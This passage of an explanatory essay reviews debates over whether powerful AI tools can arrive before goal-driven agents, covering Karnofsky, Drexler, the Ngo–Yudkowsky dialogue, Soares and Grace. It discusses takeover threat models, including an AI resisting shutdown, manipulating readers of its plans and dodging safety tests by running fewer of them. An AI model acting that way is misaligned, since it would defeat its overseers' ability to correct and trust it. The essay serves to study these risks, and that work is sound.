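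Coding agents are a better example than chess. In February 2025 programmers found Anthropic's models somewhat useful, and by November many were giving them much of their work. The models had improved in ordinary steps, but their mistakes became rare enough for people to trust them with whole tasks. Cost and habit also affect when people start using a tool, so the change in use doesn't show exactly how fast the models' ability changed.

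The argument for sudden danger is therefore right that a smooth trend in general ability doesn't guarantee a smooth trend in what AI can do to us. But MacAskill's objection still has force, because we can learn a lot from weaker systems before they succeed. Opus 4.6 got halfway through AISI's network exercise before any model finished it, and its progress could be measured by counting steps. Such evidence is available only if someone has built a test for the right ability.

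### When the last of several abilities arrives

Some dangers require several abilities at once. Suppose an attack needs three, and an AI system succeeds at them with probabilities 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. If these chances are independent, the attack succeeds 4.5% of the time. If the next model improves only the weakest ability, raising its probability of success to 0.9, the attack succeeds 81% of the time. Someone who tracked only the two strong abilities would see no change.

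A delay before the last ability arrives gives researchers time to study the others while they are less dangerous. But those abilities keep improving in the meantime. If robust goal pursuit arrives last, for example, the first AI systems to have it may already be excellent at hacking and AI research. Researchers may also be wrong about which ability is missing, because a system that can pay people may not need to do every part of a task itself.

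The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that stories like the one about Sable require a long list of unlikely events, which are very unlikely to all happen. The AI has to build weapons, blackmail people and avoid detection. Zvi replies that the AI in the book has backup plans and doesn't need every attempt to work. For example, a plan with five stages, each with an even chance of success, works 3% of the time. If the AI has three independent ways to complete each stage, each with an even chance of success, the plan works 51% of the time.

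But the three ways are independent only if failing at one doesn't ruin the others. Marcus expects people to unite and fight back after a failed attack, which could block all the remaining ways. Zvi doubts that anyone would turn off the server farms at the first sign of trouble. They disagree mainly about how people would respond to a failed attempt, which calculations about the AI's abilities can't settle.

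## The argument that AI could build powerful tools before it can pursue goals

If AI becomes able to pursue goals robustly only late in its development, people might get years of use out of it before it could oppose them. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 that powerful tools could come first, and most of them start from the example of software that already gives good advice and has no goals of its own.

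### From Google Maps to a scientist without goals

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the AI safety group where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reposted passage from the critique, uses Google Maps as its example. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky does. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another road.

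Karnofsky called this a tool AI. In his definition, which *Tools versus agents* quotes, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Suppose somebody asks for a way to prevent human suffering and the system finds two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A tool would show both plans to a person, who would reject the killing. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher. Karnofsky thought that people could run almost any software in tool mode, and that a highly capable AI in this mode could help them work out how to make AI safe.

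In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) described an economy of AI programs instead of a single one, which he called comprehensive AI services. Each service does a limited job, such as translating a text, designing an aircraft part or building another AI service. Together they could do whatever a general-purpose machine could do, although none of them would need lasting goals. Drexler's favourite example is translation. Translating superbly requires a great deal of knowledge about psychology, history and chemistry, but the job ends once the text is translated. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power only for translating.

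Drexler also had a reason to expect services first. Developing AI consists of tasks that people do now, and AI will gradually automate human tasks, so it will gradually automate AI development too. Progress could therefore speed up across the whole industry without any single machine improving itself. By the time anyone could build a general agent with open-ended goals, AI services would already do most of what people might want from it. (He did not think this made the future safe. Services could help people build dangerous agents, or help criminals.)

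In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities to show its uncertainty. People could consult it in their research or use it to judge whether an AI agent's next action was too risky. Karnofsky had treated the lack of goals as a normal feature of software. By 2025 developers were training their best models to act, so Bengio treated a system without goals as something they would have to build on purpose.

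### Why people turn tools into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen had predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that tool AIs will not remain tools for long because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

Speed is part of the reason. Suppose a bank's AI system takes an hour to assess a loan and an employee takes another hour to approve it. Removing the employee would double the bank's speed. If a better system does the assessment 100 times faster, the whole process still takes 60.6 minutes, 60 of them for the employee's approval. Removing the employee would then make the bank about 100 times faster. The incentive to remove the human check therefore grows as the AI improves.

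The check may also lose its value. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first the people chose most of the moves, and later they picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern also thinks that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its next experiment, or which data to study further, learns more from the same effort than one that takes whatever people give it. An agent can also do anything a tool can, because it can limit itself to giving advice. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when not to act.

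Gwern's argument proves less than it seems to, because it compares the best tools with the best agents, while the case for tools depends on which kind comes first. Much of what Gwern counts as agency is also mild. A program that picks its own training examples makes choices, but that is far from pursuing an outcome while people try to stop it.

His economic argument has held up better. Programmers first asked models to suggest code, and within a few years they were letting coding agents write and run it. The same model can often do either job, depending on the software around it, so a company that sells an AI tool can't be sure its customers won't turn it into an agent.

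### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky spent two long sessions arguing about this in an online chat, which MIRI later published. Richard Ngo is an AI researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, moderated. (Yudkowsky asks people not to present any of his replies as his main argument, since he chose them to answer Ngo's particular doubts.)

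Ngo suggested that AI could become much better than people at understanding the world while being much less agentic. By "agentic" he meant roughly having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. For example, a system trained to prove theorems that people give it might far surpass them at this without having any goals about the real world. If so, AI systems could help people with alignment before any AI became able to take over.

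Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. A system trained only on red cars would also learn to drive blue cars, because the skill is the same. The developer could try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. Similarly, Yudkowsky expects that an AI that becomes good enough at hard intellectual work will also gain much of what it needs to take over the world. He claims that the first system training happens to produce is unlikely to have the two separated, not that separating them is impossible.

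The comparison explains Yudkowsky's view well, but it is not evidence for it. Everyone knows that a car's colour has nothing to do with driving, but proving theorems and carrying out a takeover might require either similar abilities, like driving red and blue cars, or different ones, like driving a car and flying a helicopter.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence mostly from human history. Our ancestors evolved to chip stone handaxes and outwit one another, and their descendants built nuclear power stations with the same kind of brain. Ngo replied that AI training differs from evolution in ways that matter. Evolution selected for gaining power and hardly at all for doing science. Genes also could not pass on much knowledge, so every child had to be good at learning from scratch. He concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over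 the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he thought people would overestimate the difference in difficulty until they knew what the two tasks have in common.

Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how various human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that somebody who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any creature able to see could also hear. Since ignorance can make two abilities look either more separate or more connected than they are, pointing it out doesn't help either side. Yudkowsky's case depends on his having a better understanding of how intelligence works. He said he had not had much luck explaining that understanding, which is a good reason for others to give his case limited weight.

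They also disagreed about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. It had learned a wide range of tasks from predicting text, which counted against the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in each field. Ngo granted that this favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson. But GPT-3 could also reason to some extent without being very agentic, which favoured Ngo. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and he doubted that simply enlarging such networks would produce a truly general AI. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject, and Yudkowsky called GPT-3's abilities some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. (His doubt about enlarging networks is now hard to test, because developers also train their models with a great deal of reinforcement learning.)

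### Theorems, experiments and plans

Yudkowsky was open to the idea that an AI could do advanced mathematics safely. If aliens offered a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, he would try to build a system to find one. It would memorise many shallow patterns of proof through self-play (practice against itself) and combine them with a very deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out. AI systems have since proved new theorems, as both men would have expected.

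He considered science more dangerous for three reasons. People have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. If it also designs experiments, it has to search for actions with particular consequences, which is already a kind of planning.

Ngo replied that these requirements come in degrees. For example, analysing a file of results from a particle collider takes much less influence over the world than running a company. Yudkowsky thought the amount of influence mattered less than the underlying ability. By analogy, he said, anyone in the sixteenth century who could make one mRNA vaccine would have solved nearly all the problems of making a million.

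Ngo then imagined an AI that does brilliant research for a few hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month. It might have this limit simply because nobody had trained it on longer jobs. Yudkowsky mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered, was trained on passages of about 380 text fragments and turned out to handle passages of about 4,000.

Since then, the best models' time horizons on software tasks have grown from minutes to many hours. This weakens the hope that AI would continue to lack long-term coherence because nobody would bother to train it otherwise. Customers want longer jobs done, as Gwern's economic argument would predict. The growth doesn't show that long-term coherence appears by accident, because developers worked hard to produce it.

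In the second session Ngo described something very close to Karnofsky's tool, an AI that would take a situation and a goal and write out a plan for people to read. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner might be somewhat safer than an agent. But he argued that anybody could use about one line of code to feed it the actual state of the world and run its answers as commands. He added that people who followed a harmful plan would do the harm themselves, so it would hardly matter that the AI had only written it.

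Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its thinking on the problem it was given and 1% on manipulating the people reading its plans. Yudkowsky replied that even 1% would be lethal in a system able to design microscopic machines, if that was enough for it to work out how to kill its operators.

Drexler's partial answer is that developers can train a system to find the advice that would work best if people followed it, without rewarding it for getting them to follow it. Such a system would have no reason to spend any of its computation on persuasion. But he warns that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good. A company that measures success by how often customers accept a suggestion is already training for persuasion.

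### Whether a safe task could be powerful enough

Even if AI could do superhuman mathematics without pursuing goals, Yudkowsky doubted that this would save anyone. In his best case, only a few groups would have advanced AI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many others would have it, and one of them would build a system that destroyed the world. Someone would therefore have to use the early AI to prevent this, an intervention he calls a pivotal act.

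His standard example is to build self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't plan to do this and that there are better options, which he declines to name. He uses the example only to show how powerful an act he thinks people would need.

Yudkowsky argues that a tool safe enough to trust would be too weak to save the world. He offered to build "a very safe rock" for anyone who could save the world with a rock. In his view, people could already carry out any act that needs no dangerous intelligence, and nobody has found one that would work. He concludes that an act people can't do today must take the kind of thinking that makes an AI dangerous.

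Ngo suggested two acts. AI could help monitor every advanced AI project closely enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without suspecting each other of cheating. Or it could produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that were strong enough to convince world leaders to restrict AI development. Yudkowsky replied that governments would never accept enough monitoring, and that AI would contribute little to it anyway. He thought convincing world leaders would require superhuman manipulation, one of the worst abilities to give an AI. That seems hasty, since a demonstration that any competent laboratory can repeat may convince people because it is true, without any skill at manipulation.

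The dilemma also leaves out work that is impossible today only for lack of labour. Suppose the world depends on a million important computer programs, and an expert needs 100 hours to check each one for security flaws. That is 100 million hours, or 50,000 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. No single check requires unusual intelligence or a goal that lasts longer than a few weeks. AI that did all the checks would make the world much safer from hackers, human or artificial.

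Yudkowsky could fairly reply that this would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He judges an act by whether it prevents that, and few improvements do so alone. Ngo complained that this framing "builds in doom by default". If many smaller improvements could together keep dangerous systems under control, as Drexler hopes AI-based security services will, nobody needs a single pivotal act. This leaves open how much time those improvements would have to add up.

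Ngo also suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was even more dangerous than designing microscopic machines, because it would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

Protein folding is a better example for Ngo. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not have predicted that such a narrow system would manage this by 2021. He said that if designing microscopic machines took the same kind of thinking, people could perhaps do it with an equally safe successor to AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe that it did, but he thought the question might be important to their disagreement.

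### The argument in three premises

The case for getting tools first comes down to three premises.

1. Some task X is valuable enough that completing it would greatly reduce the danger from later AI.
2. The first AI able to do X lacks robust goal pursuit.
3. This remains true long enough for people to use the AI to do X.

All three premises have to hold for the same task. Yudkowsky can accept that a theorem prover might lack robust goal pursuit and that melting every GPU would be valuable enough, but he denies that any one task meets both conditions. Gwern's objection applies to the third premise, since people who quickly convert a tool into an agent gain little time from it.

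The second premise relies on the single-line assumption that all tasks lie on one scale of difficulty. If they do, whether X is easier than robust goal pursuit is fixed, so developers can change when AI gains each ability but not which it gains first. If tasks instead differ in difficulty along several separate scales, the order depends on how the AI is trained.

Suppose a system's abilities are scored on two scales, mathematics and persistence. Task X requires 8 points of mathematics and 2 of persistence, while robust goal pursuit requires 3 of mathematics and 7 of persistence. Developers start with a system that scores zero on both.

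| Points gained each year | X becomes possible | Robust goal pursuit becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in mathematics, 1 in persistence | after 4 years | after 7 years |
| 1 in mathematics, 2 in persistence | after 8 years | after 3½ years |

In the upper row, people have three years to use the tool. In the lower row, the dangerous ability comes first, although the two tasks are the same.

The comparison with red and blue cars amounts to saying that developers can't choose between these rows so freely. Suppose a developer trains a system only in mathematics, at 2 points a year, but every point of mathematics also brings r points of persistence. X still takes four years, as long as r is at least 0.25. The number of years between X and robust goal pursuit is then

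7 / (2r) − 4

This gap is ten years if r is 0.25 and three years if r is 0.5. If r is 0.875, the two arrive together. Ngo in effect expects r to be low, and Yudkowsky expects it to be high. These numbers are invented, but researchers could learn something about the real ones by training a model only on proofs and testing how well it keeps working toward an outcome when it meets opposition.

The argument for tools can therefore hold even if no single line separates what AI can and cannot do, as long as mathematical ability is separate enough from persistence and developers put most of their effort into mathematics. The second condition is doubtful, given what customers pay for.

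A gradual boundary is another difficulty for the second premise, where "able" and "lacks" sound like yes-or-no matters. A system might complete X in half its attempts and escape human control in one attempt out of 1,000. Whether this system counts as lacking robust goal pursuit depends on how many copies are running and whether a failed escape would alert anyone.

### Why danger should begin at one task rather than another

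Ngo asked Yudkowsky what separates an AI that plays chess at human level from one that could colonise the galaxy. Yudkowsky said there was no simple answer, but that part of the difference was the ability to learn new fields. A beaver builds excellent dams and nothing else, while humans have learned to fly into space even though evolution never prepared them for it.

Ngo pressed the point in a later online discussion, in response to an argument that looking for an AI able to plan a cure for cancer would lead people to build a dangerous agent. He asked what would happen to the argument if "cure cancer" were replaced by other tasks. He listed beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United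 States, solving alignment and taking over the galaxy.

He thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to accept it for the galaxy. The argument has the same structure in every case, so anyone who accepts it for cancer has to explain how cancer differs from chess.

Some of the tasks are easy to classify by whether they require robust goal pursuit. A chess program searches only among positions on a board. Finding a proof may be much harder, but it can also be done without acting on the outside world. Taking over the United States would require robust goal pursuit because people would resist. A company worth ten trillion dollars would face similar but milder resistance from competitors and governments.

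Curing cancer is harder to place because it involves many tasks. An AI that designs molecules while people run the trials and raise the money is mostly building tools, but one that does everything itself is closer to running a company. How agentic the AI must be therefore depends on how much of the work people do.

One participant told Ngo that a task is safe if it is easy and isolated from the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why danger should begin at that particular level of difficulty, rather than with the first AI that can do tasks half as hard or ten times as hard.

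Another participant pointed out that even chess could be a dangerous task. A person who had to beat a grandmaster by any means would get a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rather than study chess. A powerful general AI might go further and get rid of its opponents. Ngo replied that a highly agentic AI would probably do undesirable things with almost any task. But he wanted to know how agentic the first AI to manage a given task has to be, and the behavior of a highly agentic AI is very little evidence about that.

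"Half as tricky" assumes a single scale of trickiness, but Ngo's hope depends on there being several. He expects early AI, compared with people, to be much better at science than at taking over the world. Humans had the opposite strengths, since they took over the planet without solving the Riemann hypothesis. He accepts that this difference will eventually stop helping, because a system could be far better at science than at takeover and still be good enough at takeover to succeed.

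Ngo's challenge therefore applies to his own argument too. If nobody can say why danger should begin at a particular level of difficulty, the same goes for why AI should stay safe until it is useful for alignment. His list puts solving alignment after taking over the United States. He may not have meant a strict ranking, but on a single scale in that order, an AI able to solve alignment would already be able to take over the country. Ngo needs either more than one scale of difficulty or a smaller task than solving alignment, such as making one breakthrough in alignment research.

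Still, not knowing where danger begins is a bigger problem for a confident view than for an uncertain one. Suppose difficulty could be measured like weight, and danger begins somewhere between a tenth of the difficulty of X and ten times its difficulty, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain the starting point. The chance that danger begins before X is then 50%, and the chance that it begins before a task half as hard is 35%. Ngo said he was uncertain over a broad range of possibilities, which would fit these figures.

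Yudkowsky's view that survival is unlikely needs a reason to think the useful tasks fall on the dangerous side of the threshold. Soares offers one, arguing that any plan good enough to carry out a long and difficult task must keep correcting its own course. But a 35% chance of disaster is still far too high to justify going ahead just because Yudkowsky hasn't proved his case.

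## The argument that hard tasks require robust goal pursuit

Soares's argument that useful tasks are dangerous starts from how long projects go wrong. By 2023 language models could do impressive work without seeming to want anything, and critics asked when those who had predicted goal-driven agents would change their minds. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares replied that the same models also did badly at long tasks, such as large and original engineering projects. He considers the models' weakness at long tasks and their apparent lack of wants to be more or less the same fact.

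A company might ask an AI system to find, within nine months, a drug molecule that blocks a protein involved in a cancer and is safe enough to try in patients. The best candidate might turn out not to dissolve in water in month two, its replacement might poison liver cells in month four, and a supplier might stop selling a key ingredient in month six. Soares's argument about such tasks has four steps.

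1. *Long tasks meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.* The company can't warn the system about the liver problem, because nobody knows about it yet.
2. *Success means finding new routes to the same end.* A system that reacted to the dying liver cells by taking up some other interesting question about livers would never finish the programme.
3. *A system that does this reliably behaves as if it wants the end.* In Soares's definition, an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about feelings. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.
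4. *The end need not be the one its makers intended.* Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but it did so by making them want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Then they invented birth control. Training an AI to find medicines might likewise make it want something that merely accompanied success in training.

If all four steps hold, people who try to switch the system off are one more obstacle for it to get around.

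Soares acknowledges that the third step is close to true by definition and that the fourth is the least supported. A commenter on another of his posts objected that birth control is poor evidence that our aims have diverged from evolution's measure of success, because humans are far more successful than other apes by that measure. The first two steps are hard to deny for a programme like this one, but they don't specify who or what has to keep returning to the aim.

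### A plan with billions of branches

One way to keep the AI a mere adviser would be to have it write the whole plan in advance. Suppose the programme consists of 20 experiments, one after another, and each has three possible results. A complete plan must say what to do after every possible series of results, and there are

3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion

of them. A researcher who waits for each result before deciding what to do next makes only 20 decisions. Soares concludes that a reasoner is a way of compressing a plan. "Do the experiment, think about the result and carry on" is short, but it works only if something is there to do the thinking. He later accepted that this was too simple, since cruder rules can also compress a plan. For example, "if a molecule won't dissolve, try it as a salt" covers an enormous number of branches. Such rules work for problems that chemists have met before.

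Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett make a similar argument about computation in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). They argue that working out during training how to overcome every possible obstacle would take a huge amount of computation. Training a system that works out a solution when it meets an obstacle takes less, and such a system also copes better with kinds of obstacle that nobody thought of.

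They are concerned with AI that can do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They call a task hard if only a tiny fraction of the possible series of actions succeed, people can describe the result they want but not the steps to it, and the obstacles are new and varied. An AI able to do such tasks, they argue, must be approximately consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions for their results. (The word has nothing to do with ethics here.) A purely consequentialist goal satisfies

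P(success | final state, actions) = P(success | final state)

Whether a system has achieved a goal, in this sense, depends only on the outcome. "Find a molecule that kills these cancer cells and spares healthy ones" is a goal. "Never test on animals without approval" is a constraint, because whether the system obeyed depends on what it did along the way. Gillen and Barnett expect real systems to have both, with the goals accounting for most of their problem-solving.

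### Who remembers what the programme is for

Much of the drug programme is not hard in Gillen and Barnett's sense. An AI could write software that counts dying cells in microscope images, predict which of 10,000 molecules will fit the protein, or work out how to make a molecule from ingredients the company can buy. Each job takes hours or days, and a test then shows whether the result is good. The company could use a fresh copy of the AI for every job, without needing to tell any copy that the programme is about cancer.

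Deciding what to do about the liver cells is different, because nobody can check the next morning whether the decision was right. The company can alter the molecule, lower the dose or give up on the protein. The right choice depends on months of earlier failures and on remembering that the aim is a treatment, when it would be much easier to keep improving how tightly each molecule binds to the protein. Gillen and Barnett stress that a lot of this work has to happen in order, because discoveries along the way change the later steps. Several teams can test molecules at the same time, but none of them can work on the liver problem until somebody finds it.

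Someone or something therefore has to keep pursuing the goal after each failure, and it could be a chief scientist, a committee or an AI. The argument from obstacles applies to the whole arrangement of people, software and models. To conclude that the model itself must want the outcome, one also has to show that arrangements in which people keep track of the goal work much worse.

### A list of every plan that works

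Another argument locates the danger in the plans, whoever carries them out. It comes from a conversation between Raymond Arnold and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, which Arnold wrote up in paraphrase. (Ngo's list of tasks from chess to taking over the galaxy was a reply to it.)

Wentworth asks Arnold to imagine an AI that only writes plans, and a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most possible plans fail. Those that work mostly involve gaining resources, since money, equipment and influence help with almost anything. Most ways of gaining resources are bad for people, because "get more resources" is a simple instruction, while human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. So an AI that searches the list for a plan that works will probably find a harmful one.

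Arnold imagines an optimistic researcher who would read the plans and reject the bad ones. But the researcher might not recognise a bad plan, and might have to read a great many before reaching a good one. If one plan in 100 million is both effective and safe, and judging each plan takes ten hours, finding a good one by reading plans at random would take about a billion hours, or 114,000 years.

Commenters disagreed about whether this matters. One replied that machine learning doesn't need to wait for a perfect example. Researchers once taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of attempts and asking which looked more like a backflip. The robot improved long before it managed one. If each comparison could rule out half of the remaining plans, 27 comparisons would be enough to find one in 100 million. That assumption is far too optimistic for cancer research, but the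 calculation shows that it can be possible to find a good plan even when such plans are very rare. A more serious problem is that training an AI to write plans that look reasonable may favour plans with hidden faults, as Arnold suspected.

The argument also assumes that the AI draws from all possible plans, which no real system does. Almost all possible molecules are useless as medicines, yet chemists find medicines because they start with molecules similar to ones that worked. An AI trained on records of real drug programmes would mostly suggest what drug companies already do. This is less reassuring if the task is so new that there are no records of similar tasks, or if training has rewarded the AI for finding strategies that people would not have thought of.

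### Aiming at something without stopping at nothing

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks such arguments confuse two ideas of having a goal. She points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many situations without taking every good opportunity to do so. Maximising utility, which means always choosing whatever does best on one fixed measure, requires taking every such opportunity. No physical system fully does this, because it would take too much computation.

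Real systems lie on a spectrum of goal pursuit. A thermostat is near one end. A machine near the other end upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace calls systems well short of that extreme "weak pseudo-agents". One of her examples is a robot that tidies a house using a vast number of fixed reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. Another is an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and planning strategy. It doesn't invent technology for controlling customers' brains, because it never learned to behave that way.

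The tidying robot is a weak answer to Soares, because Grace herself wouldn't expect it to find new routes to its goal or to cope reliably with unfamiliar situations, and the liver problem requires both. The Walmart example is a better answer. Our drug system has to search widely among molecules, but nothing in the job requires it to search as widely among ways of forcing a supplier to sell, so it could be inventive about chemistry and still act conventionally in everything else.

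Gillen and Barnett agree that capable AI need not pursue outcomes "by any means necessary", and that being goal-directed is a matter of degree. A walking robot, for example, may recover from a gentle poke but not from being knocked over. But they question what would keep an inventive system conventional, because simple prohibitions are easy to get around. Someone who is banned from making false statements can still mislead by leaving things out. If the company forbade its AI to hide failed safety tests, the AI could comply by running fewer of the tests that its molecules tend to fail.

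Grace also expects customers to resist extreme goal-directedness. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unexpected ways. If strongly goal-driven AI keeps causing unpleasant surprises, companies have a reason to buy less goal-driven systems. She thinks they would still buy systems with more agency than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

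### Letting people and software hold the aim

The drug company could also keep control of the aim. In the discussion under Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system can be good at answering "Which action would do most to achieve X?" without wanting X. It will answer the same question about Y equally well. Each Monday the company's chief scientist could describe the latest results and ask what to do next. The aim would be part of the question, so the company could change it by asking a different one.

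Soares considered such an arrangement in an earlier comment. He thinks that an adviser needs alignment as much as any agent does if it requires new observations at every step and replies with actions nobody can understand. His argument depends on whether people understand the advice. A chemist can judge a suggestion to replace the part of a molecule that harms liver cells, but not an instruction to mix 14 substances for no apparent reason. The company could refuse to follow such an instruction, though this would slow its work.

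Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested training the system on short stretches of work. A person might rate each hour of its actions by how well they seem to serve a goal six months away. This seems more likely to produce a system that aims for good ratings than one that cares about the situation in six months. Greenblatt conceded that this might be less efficient than training on final results, but final results are slow and expensive to obtain.

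He also pointed out that people had written the software that kept the AI agents of 2023 on task, and that they could read the agents' intermediate goals in plain text. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was studying whether an AI's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, replied that the combined system still wants things. He added that it would be good if people could see and change what it wants, but that the post claimed only that ability goes with wanting, not that the wanting must be hidden or uncontrollable.

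Christiano replied that the danger comes from those further properties. If "wanting" means only that a system proposes ways around obstacles when asked, language models already wanted things in 2023, and anyone could change what they wanted by typing something else. Soares's conclusion that the AI treats its operators as an obstacle requires the AI to have a goal that stays the same when people try to change it. Christiano seems right that the four steps don't establish that it would have such a goal.

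Greenblatt's example has held up less well. He granted that it would stop applying if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, which developers have since used heavily. The software around a model can still supply persistence, but the model itself may now be quite persistent without it.

The disadvantage of keeping people involved also depends on the work. Grace observes that someone making a large financial decision loses almost nothing by getting out a calculator, and she expects the same of people who use AI tools for large, important tasks. If our drug company waits two weeks for each laboratory result, an hour's meeting about it adds almost no delay. But an agent has the advantage that it can consider the final goal in every part of its work. A separate tool for making molecules dissolve doesn't take into account that its changes also make them more poisonous.

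Gillen and Barnett think that people would slow down really new science far more. The AI will have to learn facts and skills that nobody had when its training ended, and a person can direct that learning only if they understand the problem. If they approve whatever the AI asks to learn next, the AI is "using the human as a puppet". As with Gwern's example of the bank loans, the time people take matters more as the rest of the work gets faster. A company whose robots return results within minutes would be tempted to cancel the Monday meetings to avoid the delay.

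### Persistence that ends with the task

Even if the company hands over the aim and the AI pursues it through every setback for nine months, the AI may not care about anything that happens afterwards. Grace argues that a drive to take over the world requires goals that reach far into the future. A person who cares only about winning a timed game of chess has no reason to spend that time raising money for better chess training. Most people plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so there may be little demand for AI with very distant goals.

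However, a deadline does not make the system safe in the meantime. An AI that has nine months to find a molecule, until September, has a reason to avoid being switched off in June and enough time to benefit from extra money and computing power. The goal's time limit therefore matters less than whether the system treats the company's instructions as part of the task or as an obstacle to it.

Gillen and Barnett suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an AI which has overcome a hundred obstacles while pursuing a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. If the hundred obstacles were all failed molecules, we can infer little about what the AI would do when a manager told it to stop. But in a long programme, people also create obstacles, such as a supplier who won't sell, another team that has booked the microscope, or an ethics committee that rejects an experiment. An AI that learns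 to get its way in all these cases has practised something much closer to resisting a manager.

Training could also teach the opposite lesson. If developers reward the AI for redesigning a molecule after a failed test and for accepting the committee's decision after a refusal, it may learn to persist after technical failures but accept people's decisions. Soares would doubt that this lesson survives in situations very unlike the training. That is a fair worry, but it concerns how well training generalises, which can't be inferred from the need for persistence alone.

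### Whether science or stubbornness comes first

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI begins to work well in fields far beyond its training but the goals people tried to give it fail to carry over. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later commentary, argues that many readers overlook the specific mechanisms he proposes for this.

A commenter on Soares's post said that many kinds of training will teach the logic of thinking accurately, and asked why AI shouldn't learn something close to that well before it learns the logic of pursuing a goal coherently, for example by avoiding shutdown. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky would call the two basically the same thing. The commenter compared this to someone arguing, before the industrial revolution, that because matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, people who can produce enormous amounts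 of energy will soon produce enormous amounts of matter. The premise is true, but two things can be closely related in theory and very far apart in practice. Making 70 kilograms of matter takes about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what the whole world uses in four days.

There is little direct evidence about the size of the gap in AI. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) compared animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models, and his results suggest that smarter things tend to be less coherent, the opposite of what one would expect from Soares's argument.

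One participant in a related online debate partly answered the commenter's question by saying that a system could get better at solving problems in every field without getting better at breaking new problems down into ones it has already solved. It would become more capable without becoming more coherent over long periods. The drug company could use it to predict how molecules behave, but it could not work out how to start on the liver problem. Superhuman science could arrive well before coherent goals if it means better predictions, but running the whole programme already requires much of that coherence, as Gillen and Barnett argue.

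### How the link grows with length and novelty

Christiano also asked Soares for an example of a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. Another commenter repeated a test Soares had suggested in reply to a similar question. The test was to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it came up with ideas alignment researchers had later. But Soares had said that this only tangentially tested the relevant ability. A sceptic predicted that AI would write books full of foreshadowing without having goals that carry over from one situation to another, but couldn't say how to measure whether a system was still "tool-like". Someone replied that this was almost the whole disagreement.

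The difficulty is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that any unforeseen obstacle ends the drug programme unless the system finds a way around it, and that its chances at different obstacles are independent. To complete the programme half the time, it needs these success rates:

| Unforeseen obstacles | Success rate needed at each one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 40 | 98% |

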